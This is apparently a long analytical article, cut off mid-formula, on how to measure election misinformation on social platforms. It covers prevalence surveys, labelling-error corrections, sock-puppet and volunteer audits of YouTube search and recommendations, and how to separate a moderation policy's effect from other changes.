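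Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation was visibly labelled as synthetic. This figure is a share of a total, whereas TikTok's announcement that it had labelled 75.7 million videos gave only a count. Science Feedback also reports 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and describes these as the labelled share on each platform. That can't be right, because the overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform. The three numbers add up to about 16.5%, so each is probably the platform's labelled posts as a share of the AI-generated posts on all platforms.

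### Did misinformation on YouTube really increase?

YouTube's estimate rose by 3.8 percentage points between the waves. Each of its intervals extends about 1.65 points either side of the estimate. For two independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is

√(1.65² + 1.65²) ≈ 2.3 points

so the rise lies somewhere between 1.5 and 6.1 points. An unlucky sample is a poor explanation for it. TikTok's rise of 4.8 points also exceeds its margin, which is about 3.5. LinkedIn's fall of 1.3 points just exceeds its margin of 1.1, although Science Feedback describes that change as not significant. (Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is larger than chance would readily produce.)

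These margins don't account for the choice of search terms, and a different set of fact-checkers would have written a different list. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, used the first-wave data to estimate how much this matters. They redrew the list of terms at random, so that some terms dropped out and others counted twice, then redrew the posts found by those terms and recalculated prevalence. They also simulated labelling mistakes, based on how often a senior fact-checker's review had changed a junior colleague's labels.

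| First-wave estimate | Sampling error only | Sampling, labelling and search terms |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 6.8% (5.4–8.4) | 8.2% (5.7–11.0) |
| TikTok | 20.1% (17.9–22.6) | 20.7% (14.8–26.9) |
| X | 8.7% (7.3–10.4) | 9.3% (6.6–13.6) |

Most of the extra width comes from the search terms. The researchers could run this test only for TikTok, YouTube and X, because they had no record of which term found each post on the other platforms. The narrower intervals for Facebook and Instagram therefore don't show that those estimates are more reliable.

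Nobody has published the same analysis for the second wave, so testing YouTube's rise against this wider uncertainty requires an assumption. If the October estimate has the same margin as the first one, about 2.65 points, the margin on the difference is about 3.7 points, and the rise of 3.8 points barely exceeds it. If the October margin instead grew in proportion to the estimate, the margin on the difference would be about 4.8 points, which is larger than the rise. TikTok's rise is smaller than its margin even under the first assumption, which gives a margin of about 8.6 points.

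The test is too strict in that it assumes the two sets of search terms are unrelated, when Science Feedback used the same search framework in both waves. A term that returns unusually many falsehoods in April will probably do so in October too, so part of the resulting error cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

A change in how the team collected videos is harder to dismiss. In the first wave, the team collected 15,007 YouTube videos with a system that imitated a user's searches and also recorded the recommended videos. For the second wave, YouTube gave the team access to its API, which lets software request data directly. The two methods together produced 59,077 videos, and the average number of views per video fell from about 144,000 to 74,000. On TikTok, where the team also added an API, the collection grew from about 15,000 videos to 107,000, and average views fell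 from over 500,000 to about 23,000.

Weighting by views reduces the influence of the less popular videos, but the old and new collections may still not be comparable. Science Feedback could check this with fairly little work by recalculating October's YouTube prevalence using only the videos the original method found. If the estimate stayed near 12%, the rise would be much more convincing. For now, misinformation on these topics may well have become more common on YouTube, but part of the increase could come from the new collection method.

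The broad agreement between the waves suggests that the results are not mostly noise. Science Feedback argues that this agreement confirms its method, but a method that collects too many false posts will probably do so every time, so two similar results can't rule out a bias that affects both.

### How labelling mistakes can hide a success

Suppose a platform halves the prevalence of election misinformation from 1% to 0.5%. An auditor samples posts before and after, and the people labelling them recognise 90% of the false posts (their sensitivity) and correctly clear 98% of the others (their specificity).

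Before the change, 10 of every 1,000 posts are false, and the labellers catch 9 of them. They also wrongly flag 2% of the other 990, or about 20 posts. The auditor therefore reports a prevalence of 2.9%, though over two-thirds of the flagged posts were flagged by mistake. After the change, 5 of every 1,000 posts are false. The labellers catch 4.5 of them on average but still wrongly flag about 20 others, so the auditor reports 2.4%. The reported prevalence falls by only about 15%, even though the policy halved the true prevalence.

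The general relationship is

reported prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the unrounded figures, (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 gives 1%, and (0.0244 − 0.02) / 0.88 gives 0.5%.

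The formula removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision. With perfect labels, an auditor would need about 4,700 posts before the change and 4,700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With the labellers in this example, the auditor would need about 21,000 each time. Larger falls can be detected with far fewer posts. With perfect labels, about 430 each time would be enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

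The correction also depends heavily on knowing the specificity accurately. If the auditor believes it is 97.5% when it is really 98%, the formula turns a reported 2.88% into 0.4% instead of 1%. Changing labellers between samples can also mislead the auditor. If the new labellers have a specificity of 97.5%, the reported prevalence rises slightly, from 2.88% to 2.94%, even though the true figure has halved. The safest approach is to mix the posts from both periods and give them to the same people without dates. If a post's content reveals its date, the auditor can at least have the new team relabel some of the old posts.

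SIMODS estimates its labelling errors through a second review. One fact-checker in each country labelled every post, and another independently labelled about a fifth of them. The two then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the resulting changes to correct for errors in the posts that only the first fact-checker had labelled. This raised the first-wave estimate for YouTube from 6.8% to 8.3%, which is as large as some real changes an auditor might want to detect. For Facebook in France, the estimate rose from 16.0% to 21.3%.

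These corrections are based on about 100 double-checked posts for each platform in each country, only a few of which were likely to be misinformation. They also assume that the label the fact-checkers agree on is correct. If both fact-checkers misunderstand a country's election law in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label and the correction will not account for the error.

An auditor should report how often fact-checkers disagreed about whether a post was misinformation, because the raw agreement rate is also lowered by disagreements that don't affect prevalence. In the second wave, the two fact-checkers chose the same category 85% of the time. In 138 cases, one called a post credible and the other called it unverifiable. Those disagreements have no effect on prevalence because both categories go into the denominator.

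Automated labelling could make samples of 21,000 posts affordable. In 2025, Science Feedback tested three language models, and the best was only 50% to 70% accurate at identifying misinformation, depending on the language. Those models are now well out of date. Anyone using a newer one can have fact-checkers label a random subset of the same posts, estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity from those labels, and use them to correct the model's results. The same method can correct the results of the classifiers that some audits of YouTube's recommendations use.

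### Deciding what counts as false

Checking posts one at a time is slow, so many researchers rate the source instead and count everything from an unreliable account or website as misinformation. This lets them analyse millions of posts, but it also means they count an unreliable site's accurate weather forecast as misinformation and miss a false claim from a respected newspaper. Source ratings would not help with the Kentucky voting-machine video unless someone had already rated the account that posted it.

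SIMODS uses source ratings for a separate indicator. It classes an account as "low-credibility" if fact-checkers find at least two false or misleading posts, which gives accounts that post often more chances to qualify. In October 2025, low-credibility YouTube channels received about 11 times as many likes, comments and shares per post, relative to their followers, as high-credibility ones. For views, the ratio was about five. Science Feedback treats the gap as a sign that algorithms amplify misleading content, although users might react more to such posts.

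This indicator has a serious gap for elections because the main analysis excludes the accounts of politicians and parties. It is reasonable to analyse those accounts separately, but a candidate who falsely claims victory could be the most important source of misinformation in the election.

Borderline posts complicate the measurement even when fact-checkers examine each one. An accurate report that a county added 20,000 mail-in votes at 3 a.m. can suggest fraud to someone who doesn't know that the county counts those votes last. Including borderline posts raises the October figure from 25% to 40.5% on TikTok and from 12.3% to 26% on YouTube.

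The choice of category can also change the trend. By the narrow definition, Facebook's figure was roughly stable between the waves, at 13.4% and then 14.9%. With borderline and abusive posts included, it rose from 26.8% to 33.6%, well beyond the margin of error. Because a critic and a defender of Meta could each pick an accurate number, an auditor should commit to a main definition before seeing the results and publish the results for the other definitions alongside it.

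The labellers' own politics could also affect the estimate. In the first wave, Amarasinghe and colleagues found a prevalence of 17.5% in French posts and 5.0% in Spanish ones, before correcting for labelling errors. French users may see more misinformation, or the French labellers may have been stricter, since a different team labelled each country's posts. A second labeller from the same organisation wouldn't reveal a standard that the whole team shares. To check for this, the teams could label translations of each other's posts. For a US election, an auditor could recruit labellers from both parties, hide the names of the people who posted, and report how much the estimate depends on who did the labelling. If Republicans and Democrats disagree about the level of prevalence but agree that it halved, the evidence of a fall is fairly strong.

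### Deleted posts and missing data

A platform can lower its measured prevalence of misinformation by deleting posts after people have seen them. Suppose a sample of 500 posts contains 50 false ones, a prevalence of 10%. Before anyone labels the sample, the platform removes 20 of the false posts. The auditor drops the missing posts and finds 30 false ones among 480, or 6.3%, even though users had already seen all 50.

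In the first SIMODS wave, Amarasinghe and colleagues dropped 165 of 12,000 sampled posts because one or both fact-checkers could no longer open them. Even if all 165 had been false, overall prevalence would have risen by only around two percentage points. Saving a copy of each post at collection would avoid this loss, but it would not recover posts that vanished before collection, which are a bigger unknown. The team collected posts from X every day and from Facebook and Instagram within four days, but in the second wave it used YouTube's API retroactively, which gave YouTube more time to delete videos before they were collected.

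Platforms could supply the missing data. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers who study risks such as harm to elections have a right to request publicly accessible data from the largest platforms. In December 2024, Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, and only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok granted access to its API two weeks after the first wave began. X refused, saying that the project did not meet the law's requirements, and by February 2026 it had not answered an appeal made 13 months earlier.

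Meta did not reply to the request. Its existing research tool let the researchers download Facebook posts only from pages with at least 15,000 likes or followers and from verified profiles with at least 25,000 followers. A false claim spreading through many small accounts would be mostly missing from that data. The APIs from TikTok and YouTube were more useful, but neither can produce a random sample, so the researchers still had to choose search terms.

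None of the platforms supplied data on whether misleading posts earned money for their creators. Science Feedback submitted six requests in January 2026 through a new EU portal for non-public data and had received no response when it published its second report.

The Commission has started to enforce the wider transparency rules. It fined X €120 million for breaching them, and the US government is supporting Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, as MediaPost reported in *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Peers notes that in August the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services under the strictest rules.

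Science Feedback has proposed a way to get usable data without giving researchers permanent access to everything. For a fixed period, such as the month around an election, a platform would draw a random sample of posts and sign a statement explaining exactly how it drew them. The sample would include posts that the platform later edited or removed, along with the number of times users had seen them. This would remove the uncertainty over search terms and most of the problem of deleted posts. Fact-checkers would still have to decide which posts were false, and outsiders would need a way to verify that the platform had drawn the sample as described.

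## Testing what search and recommendations show users

Prevalence estimates average over everything people saw, however they came to see it. They don't show which results someone gets when searching YouTube for "voter fraud", or which video plays next after one about stolen ballots. An outsider can test this by running chosen searches, playing chosen videos, and recording what the platform shows in response.

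The auditor also needs a standard to judge the results against, such as the platform's own promises. Tech Policy Press' *YouTube and the Big Lie* reports that before the 2022 midterms, YouTube promised to recommend authoritative national and local news sources and to act against videos alleging widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

### Choosing searches and starting videos

A search is worth testing if many people make it or if it is likely to turn up falsehoods. Zade, Wack and colleagues tested both kinds in an audit of Google around the 2020 election. They ran ten general terms, such as "ballots", and ten conspiratorial ones, such as "voter fraud", all from 20 cities. If only the conspiratorial terms return falsehoods, people mostly have to look for falsehoods to find them.

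Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023), in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, audited YouTube using searches from two sources. The first was Google Trends, which gave them the most and least popular YouTube searches about the 2020 election. They included the rare searches because conspiracy theorists can take over the results for a phrase that hardly anyone else uses. The second source was the tags that uploaders had attached to videos shared on Twitter by accounts promoting fraud claims. After removing duplicates, off-topic terms and anything longer than five words, they had 88 searches. The length limit probably made the test easier for YouTube, since reliable videos are most likely to be missing from the results for long, very specific phrases.

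An auditor testing recommendations must choose which videos to start from. Juneja and colleagues began with about 12,000 YouTube videos that earlier researchers had collected from tweets about voter fraud, of which about 8,900 were still online. They labelled 890 of the most viewed and kept the top 15 that supported election misinformation, the top 15 that opposed it and 15 neutral ones. Popular videos are a reasonable choice because people plausibly watch them. But all of these had survived YouTube's moderation, and the researchers acknowledge that YouTube might have tailored the recommendations beside such well-known videos. Newer and more obscure videos would have been a harder test for YouTube.

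### Simulated users or real ones

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run the accounts themselves, so they can change one thing at a time. Real users differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which differences affect what they are shown. Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, audited YouTube this way in 2019, using five conspiracy theories, including ones about vaccines and the moon landing. They created more than 150 accounts that differed in age, gender, location and watch history. For new accounts, age, gender and location made no significant difference to the misinformation in search results. Watch history did affect recommendations.

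Sock puppets differ from real users, few of whom have watched 20 conspiracy videos and nothing else. A platform may also not respond to a sock puppet's activity as researchers intend. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) examined the data TikTok held on its test accounts and found that the recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows. An auditor who didn't check for this could wrongly conclude that liking a video has no effect. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes one way to check. The researchers trained 25 accounts on matched left-leaning and right-leaning channels, then looked at about 60 recommended videos per account to see whether they reflected that leaning.

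In a crowd-sourced audit, volunteers supply accounts with years of real history, but these volunteers are harder to find and keep. Of the 575 people who filled in Juneja and colleagues' screening survey, 400 qualified, 99 took part and 94 stayed for all nine days. They came from Twitter and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and had to let a browser extension use their YouTube accounts, so they were probably not typical viewers.

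Volunteers also choose what to watch, so if someone's recommendations are full of videos about election fraud, YouTube may have pushed them or the person may have kept clicking on them. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by having volunteers sign in to their own accounts, start from a randomly assigned video and follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation. Juneja and colleagues went further and had the extension do all the watching and searching in background windows. Both designs show what YouTube would show a real account after a particular series of actions, but they don't measure how often the account's owner sees falsehoods in ordinary use.

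### Building a control

Two people with identical settings can get different recommendations by chance. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) found that repeated runs of the same sock puppet, a fake account set up for testing, shared only about 70% of their recommended videos. If an auditor compared one Republican with one Democrat and found that 30% of their videos differed, chance alone could explain the difference. Tomlein and colleagues therefore ran ten copies of each sock puppet. For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), researchers ran two X accounts that differed only in name and gender, saved both feeds every half hour for four weeks, and averaged the results.

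Hussein and colleagues removed other sources of noise by running searches at the same time on identical machines with the same browser version. They also waited 20 minutes between searches, because researchers had earlier found that one Google search could affect the results of another up to 11 minutes later.

The right control depends on what the auditor wants to isolate. To isolate the effect of a person's account history, Juneja and colleagues compared a signed-in window with an incognito window on the same computer. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a feed's ranking by comparing each account's algorithmic feed with its chronological one in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested user controls such as TikTok's "Not Interested" button by cloning sock puppets after an identical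 first run, so that one copy could press the button while the other carried on as before.

Signing out doesn't always produce a clean control, because visits to other sites may still affect recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent signed-out browsers to news articles, including some that fact-checkers had tagged as misinformation, and then back to YouTube's homepage. In Chrome, which allowed Google to track the visits, the text of the recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. In Brave, which blocks trackers, there was no such increase. The result is preliminary, and a video debunking a claim can resemble it as closely as a video promoting it. Still, an auditor should start each signed-out session with empty browser storage and visit no other sites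 before the platform being tested.

### Turning a page of results into a score

Juneja and colleagues labeled each video 1 if it supported misinformation about the 2020 election, −1 if it opposed the misinformation, and 0 if it was neutral, irrelevant, in a foreign language or deleted.

Two people who labelled 196 videos separately still disagreed about a third of them after several discussions, so the team brought in more researchers to settle the rules. They counted footage of witnesses alleging fraud at a hearing as supporting misinformation unless the title, description or opening gave some context. They counted satire about the claims as opposing them. All the labellers leaned left or centre-left, which the researchers say may have affected these rules.

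The misinformation bias score combines the labels on a page and gives more weight to higher results. Hussein and colleagues devised it for their 2019 audit:

score = Σ *xᵣ*(*n* − *r* + 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of results, *r* is a result's rank and *xᵣ* is its label. On a page of five results, the first has a weight of 5 and the last a weight of 1. Suppose the labels from top to bottom are 0, −1, −1, 1 and 0. The weighted sum is

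(0 × 5) + (−1 × 4) + (−1 × 3) + (1 × 2) + (0 × 1) = −5

The weights add up to 15, so the score is −5/15, or −0.33. Scores range from −1, if every video opposes the misinformation, to 1, if every video supports it.

Juneja and colleagues print the denominator as *n*(*n* + 1), without dividing by two. That must be a mistake, because a page containing only supporting videos would then score 0.5, although they state that the scale runs to 1. *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation* (Juneja, 2023), a dissertation that reprints the 2019 audit, gives the denominator as *n*(*n* + 1)/2, as do Tomlein and colleagues. The error can't change a score's sign, so it doesn't affect the main finding about search.

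A more serious problem is that debunking videos cancel out false ones in the score. If the supporting video in the example moved to the top and pushed the next three down, the score would be 0, the same as for a page of cooking videos. A page can also have a negative score and still contain several false videos. An auditor measuring exposure to misinformation should also report the share of supporting videos.

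### What 99 volunteers' searches returned

Juneja and colleagues ran their audit in 2022, about two years after the presidential election. Each day, the extension saved the volunteer's YouTube homepage and played five starting videos for two minutes each. From each, it followed the "up next" recommendation, the video that YouTube plays automatically, five times. It then ran the 88 searches. The starting videos supported election misinformation on days one to three, were neutral on days four to six and opposed misinformation on days seven to nine. Between these blocks, the extension deleted the history it had created.

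Signed-in and incognito searches returned almost the same videos, and Democrats, Republicans and independents got similar results. For 84 of the 88 searches, the average score was negative, meaning the top ten results leaned towards debunking. The exceptions were "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage", "ballots thrown out" and "stop the seal". The last may be a misspelling of "stop the steal" that uploaders used as a tag. If so, it is a phrase that news organisations would not think to cover.

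Searches that mentioned fraud returned results that leaned further towards debunking than those for general searches such as "presidential election 2020". Juneja and colleagues infer that YouTube gave the fraud searches more attention. That's plausible, but news outlets also put the word "fraud" in the titles of their debunkings, so simple keyword matching would produce some of the same pattern.

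The audit's search results contained 4,901 different videos, of which 103 (about 2%) supported misinformation and 959 opposed it. These counts don't account for how often each video appeared or how high it ranked. Ninety-nine people running 88 searches a day for nine days would produce about 78,000 pages of results, but nearly everyone got the same results, so the number of independent observations is closer to 88.

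### Where the recommendations led

Recommendations varied much more from person to person. The signed-in and incognito trails contained very different videos but did not differ significantly in the amount of misinformation. For these starting videos, there is little sign that people's account histories steered them towards misinformation.

The starting video seemed to matter more. By Juneja and colleagues' scores, trails that began with a supporting video contained the most misinformation and trails that began with an opposing one contained the least. They call this a filter bubble, but a weak one, because less than 2% of all steps went from one supporting video to another.

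That percentage is low partly because most steps began at a neutral or irrelevant video. In the trails from supporting videos, for example, only 23.53% of independents' steps began at a supporting video, and 1.78% went from one supporting video to another. A supporting video therefore led straight to another 7.6% of the time (1.78/23.53). The table gives this figure for each group, along with the share of all recommended videos that supported misinformation. Both come from the percentages of steps that Juneja and colleagues published.

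| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of recommended videos that supported misinformation** | | | |
| Supporting starting video | 1.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Neutral starting video | 3.3% | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Opposing starting video | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| **Chance that a supporting video led straight to another** | | | |
| Supporting starting video | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.6% |
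| Neutral starting video | 23% | 17% | 18% |

Starting videos that supported misinformation led to more of it than opposing videos did, but in all three groups they led to less than neutral videos did. That second result contradicts the order of the researchers' scores. The most likely explanation is that the scores include the starting video. In the trails from supporting videos, more of the recommended videos opposed misinformation than supported it (8.5% versus 1.8% for Democrats), so the recommendations alone should give a negative score, but the researchers report a positive one. Counting the starting video, which has a label of 1 and the greatest weight, would account for the difference. If the scores do include it, much of the apparent filter bubble comes from the researchers' choice of starting videos.

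The evidence is better for a bubble of videos that oppose misinformation. When the starting video opposed misinformation, about a quarter of the recommended videos did too.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. When a trail from a neutral video reached a supporting one, the next video was also supporting about one time in five. The popular surviving videos used as starting points may have been unusually safe, with other false videos more likely to lead to each other. But this figure is based on only about 50 steps, and one popular mislabeled video could account for many of them.

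The order of the experiment could also explain the result. Every volunteer's account went through the supporting videos first and the neutral ones next. If deleting the history didn't completely remove its influence, the neutral trails would contain extra misinformation because of what the account had watched in the first three days. The researchers had tested the deletion on only a few searches and videos. Giving different volunteers the three blocks in different orders would have shown whether the order mattered.

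### Was YouTube "largely successful"?

Juneja and colleagues conclude that YouTube had been "largely successful" in removing election misinformation from its searches. That fairly describes what people would have found in 2022 with the searches the team tried. It is much weaker as a judgement on YouTube's policy, because nobody had run the same searches before the policy began in December 2020, and the results might already have leaned towards debunking.

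If the results did improve, the reason could be that YouTube ranked false videos lower, that it deleted them, or simply that news outlets uploaded more debunkings. The audit contains some evidence for the last two explanations. About a quarter of the original 12,000 videos had been deleted or made private, although their uploaders may have taken some of them down. People had labelled 124 videos as supporting the fraud claims, to train the researchers' software, and 67 of these were no longer on YouTube by the time of the analysis. There were also plenty of debunking videos for YouTube to show. CNN videos appeared in the results for 62% of searches, and MSNBC and CNN supplied the most videos opposing the fraud claims.

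The researchers could have learned more about ranking by searching for the tags of each of the 101 supporting videos they had already found online. If a video is still online but doesn't appear in a search for its own tags, while less relevant videos do, YouTube has probably ranked it down.

The labels add more uncertainty. The audit collected 46,998 different videos, too many to watch, so a machine-learning classifier labelled most of them. It labelled 431, about 0.9%, as supporting misinformation. The classifier's error rate was 9%. If that rate held across the collection, about 4,200 labels would be wrong, roughly ten times the number of videos labelled as supporting misinformation.

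Many of those errors would be harmless, such as confusing a neutral video with an irrelevant one, since both get a 0. The number of supporting videos the classifier missed matters more, but it is almost impossible to infer from an overall error rate. If the classifier missed half of them, the collection would contain another 431 supporting videos, yet missing them would add less than one percentage point to the error rate. Nobody can correct the count of 431 for labelling error without knowing how many the classifier missed.

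The classifier used the channel's political leaning as one of its inputs, which probably made it more accurate overall but could also make it more likely to label a video from a right-leaning channel as misinformation. The finding that Fox News supplied the most supporting videos may therefore partly reflect an assumption that right-leaning channels supply the most.

### Repeating an audit

The best available comparison over time covers conspiracy theories rather than elections. In March 2021, Tomlein and colleagues repeated part of Hussein and colleagues' 2019 audit, with the same five theories, many of the same searches and the same scoring. They expected an improvement because YouTube had announced new measures against misinformation in the meantime, but the average search score moved from −0.46 to −0.42, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

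Some changes within topics were larger than the changes in the averages. The recommendation scores below are averages of the labels, not weighted by rank. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Topic | Search, 2019 | Search, 2021 | Recommendations, 2019 | Recommendations, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | −0.20 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
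| Flat earth | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Moon landing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.08 | −0.32* |
| Vaccines | −0.80 | −0.63* | −0.28 | 0.00* |

The search score for vaccines got significantly worse, mainly because debunking videos fell from 85% to 61% of the results while neutral ones rose from 12% to 35%. The share promoting misinformation rose only from about 3% to 4%. Tomlein and colleagues suggest that new videos about COVID-19 may explain the change. An auditor who looked only at the score could mistake an increase in ordinary news coverage for a failure of moderation.

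The chemtrails results changed partly because Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title, and the flat-earth results changed partly because one conspiracy channel had become more active. YouTube caused neither of these events. Repeating an audit shows whether the results have changed, but an auditor has to look at the videos to find out why.

Tomlein and colleagues also tested how recommendations respond to much heavier viewing than in Juneja and colleagues' study. Each sock puppet watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, playing up to half an hour of each video. For 9/11, the share of recommended videos that promoted misinformation rose from 14% to 43% after the conspiracy videos, then fell to 13% after the debunking ones. For the moon landing, watching conspiracy videos had no significant effect. Juneja and colleagues' volunteers watched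 only a few two-minute clips a day, so that study can't rule out an effect like the one for 9/11 among people who watch election conspiracy videos for hours.

In *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content*, Juneja and Mitra (2020) report that accounts in the 2019 audit that had watched anti-vaccine videos got less misinformation in their recommendations than other accounts, but more in their search results. YouTube had promised that year to act against vaccine misinformation, and an auditor who tested only recommendations would have concluded that it had clearly succeeded.

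### Did sceptics see more fraud videos?

Bisbee and colleagues collected their data from 29 October to 8 December 2020, ending the day before YouTube began banning new videos that alleged election fraud. They asked 361 volunteers how much they doubted the election's legitimacy. Each volunteer then clicked through 20 videos, which produced about 410 recommendations per person.

YouTube showed the most sceptical volunteers about eight more videos about election fraud than the least sceptical, or roughly 2% of their recommendations. Most of the extra videos either endorsed Trump's claims or reported them neutrally. Endorsing videos were significantly more common among people who were specifically worried about how officials were handling fraudulent ballots. The volunteers' clicks during the study can't explain the gap, because they started from random videos and followed fixed rules for what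 to click.

Sceptics' earlier behaviour might explain why they saw more videos about election fraud. Many could have subscribed to conservative channels that began covering fraud that autumn, in which case YouTube was only showing them new videos from channels they had chosen. The researchers had no data on subscriptions. The gap shrank but did not disappear when they accounted for party, age and other characteristics, or for the watch histories that some volunteers supplied. They argue that the unadjusted gap deserves more emphasis, because YouTube uses much of this information to decide what to recommend.

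Bisbee and colleagues' audit can't serve as the "before" measurement that Juneja and colleagues lacked, because the two audits aren't comparable. Bisbee and colleagues recorded every recommendation on each page, whereas Juneja and colleagues followed only the first. Bisbee and colleagues' main count includes any video about election fraud, even a neutral news report. They also grouped people by their doubts about the election, while Juneja and colleagues grouped them by party, although they had asked their volunteers about the 2020 result and could have compared sceptics with everyone else.

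### Election audits since 2025

Most newer election audits concern TikTok or X, and many measure political balance instead of misinformation. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) ran 323 experiments with sock puppets in Texas, New York and Georgia. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts trained on Democratic ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a similar audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who used 120 sock puppets on X during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from X showing their posts to people who didn't follow them. The audit before Germany's 2025 election also compared how visible each party was. A platform could favour one party using only accurate posts,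 so these results can't show whether it reduced misinformation.

Duskin and colleagues did measure misinformation, although their data come from the 2022 midterms, before Twitter became X. They set up 20 accounts that each began by following one Senate candidate and gradually followed more people. Twitter restricted two accounts, which left gaps in their data, so the researchers analysed the other 18. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, each account recorded the first 50 tweets in its algorithmic feed and the first 50 in its chronological feed.

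Accounts that mostly followed right-leaning users were shown at least one tweet about a false or unsupported election rumour in 14.2% of chronological sessions and 28.3% of algorithmic ones. The difference was not significant for left-leaning or neutral accounts. The right-leaning result comes from only five accounts and compares 34 sessions with 68. The count may also include tweets that corrected a rumour, because the researchers identified tweets by subject and did not check whether each one was false.

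The results differ on a second measure of misinformation, links to unreliable websites. For the same right-leaning accounts, these links appeared in 92.5% of chronological sessions but only 27.1% of algorithmic ones, mainly because Twitter's algorithm showed far fewer links of any kind. As a share of links, unreliable sites barely changed for right-leaning accounts (31.5% and 29.3%) and rose from 3.8% to 9% for left-leaning ones.

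Audit results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes an attempt to reproduce earlier work on how TikTok personalises its feed. The attempt took about nine person-months and found that the situation had changed significantly in three years. The paper argues for continuous, largely automated audits instead of single studies. None of these newer studies repeats Juneja and colleagues' 88 searches under the looser rules that YouTube adopted in 2023.

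## Separating the policy's effect from changes in supply

Many people would have stopped making videos about the 2020 presidential count by 2022, whatever YouTube did. So even if someone had run Juneja and colleagues' 88 searches in November 2020 and found twice as many false videos as the 2022 audit did, the comparison would not show that YouTube's ban caused the fall.

The effect of a policy is

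effect = *Y*₁ − *Y*₀

where *Y*₁ is an outcome under the policy, such as weekly views of false claims, and *Y*₀ is the counterfactual, the views those claims would have had in the same weeks without it. Nobody can observe *Y*₀. Researchers estimate it from the platform's own past, from another platform or from both, and they get it wrong if they miss something else that changed at about the same time.

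### Other things that change around an election

Interest in fraud claims follows the news. Pisharody, Norton and colleagues, in *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact*, tracked how often people searched Google and YouTube for phrases associated with denying election results. Interest was generally low but rose sharply around the November 2022 midterms and again around Donald Trump's indictment in Georgia in August 2023. If a platform introduces a rule a month after an election and claims about that election then decline, they would usually have declined anyway.

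Platforms also time policy changes around events that can themselves affect the supply of misinformation. On 9 December 2020, YouTube said it would start removing videos alleging election fraud because "enough states have certified their election results to determine a President-elect", according to an announcement quoted by TheBlaze. Certification also gave people who had hoped to overturn the result a reason to give up. YouTube toughened the penalties on 7 January, the day after the attack on the Capitol. When a company acts at a peak, the numbers tend to fall afterwards even if the policy does nothing.

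A company may change several things at once. Pitt Cyber's timeline shows that when Meta announced the end of its US fact-checking programme in January 2025, it also resumed personalising political content in users' feeds, which it had previously limited. If Americans saw more election falsehoods on Facebook that spring, either change could have caused this.

Posters also adapt to policies. Once a platform starts deleting videos about "voter fraud", some uploaders will talk about "ballot irregularities" instead, and a researcher who counts posts by keyword will mistake the change in wording for a drop in misinformation. New AI tools can hide a policy's effect. If they double the number of false videos that people upload and the policy stops half of them, users will see as many as before. There are few baselines for AI-generated posts, and even Science Feedback recorded them only in its second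 wave.

Researchers can also lose access to the data they were using. Pisharody and colleagues collected Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which Meta has since closed, so nobody can extend their series to the 2024 election in the same way. *The Big Ban Theory* (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad loss of access to platform data that later efforts have not reversed. If a study has to switch to a narrower source halfway through, the switch can look like a drop in misinformation.

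### Whether deterred posters count

The policy itself causes some changes in supply. VICE News reported that after YouTube announced its ban, Right Side Broadcasting Network, a pro-Trump channel with over a million subscribers, said it was quitting YouTube and might start a channel on Rumble, a rival video site. YouTube didn't have to delete any videos alleging election fraud that the channel then posted elsewhere.

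Whether YouTube should get credit for them depends on the question. Weekly views of false claims are roughly

*V* = *S* × *k* × *v*

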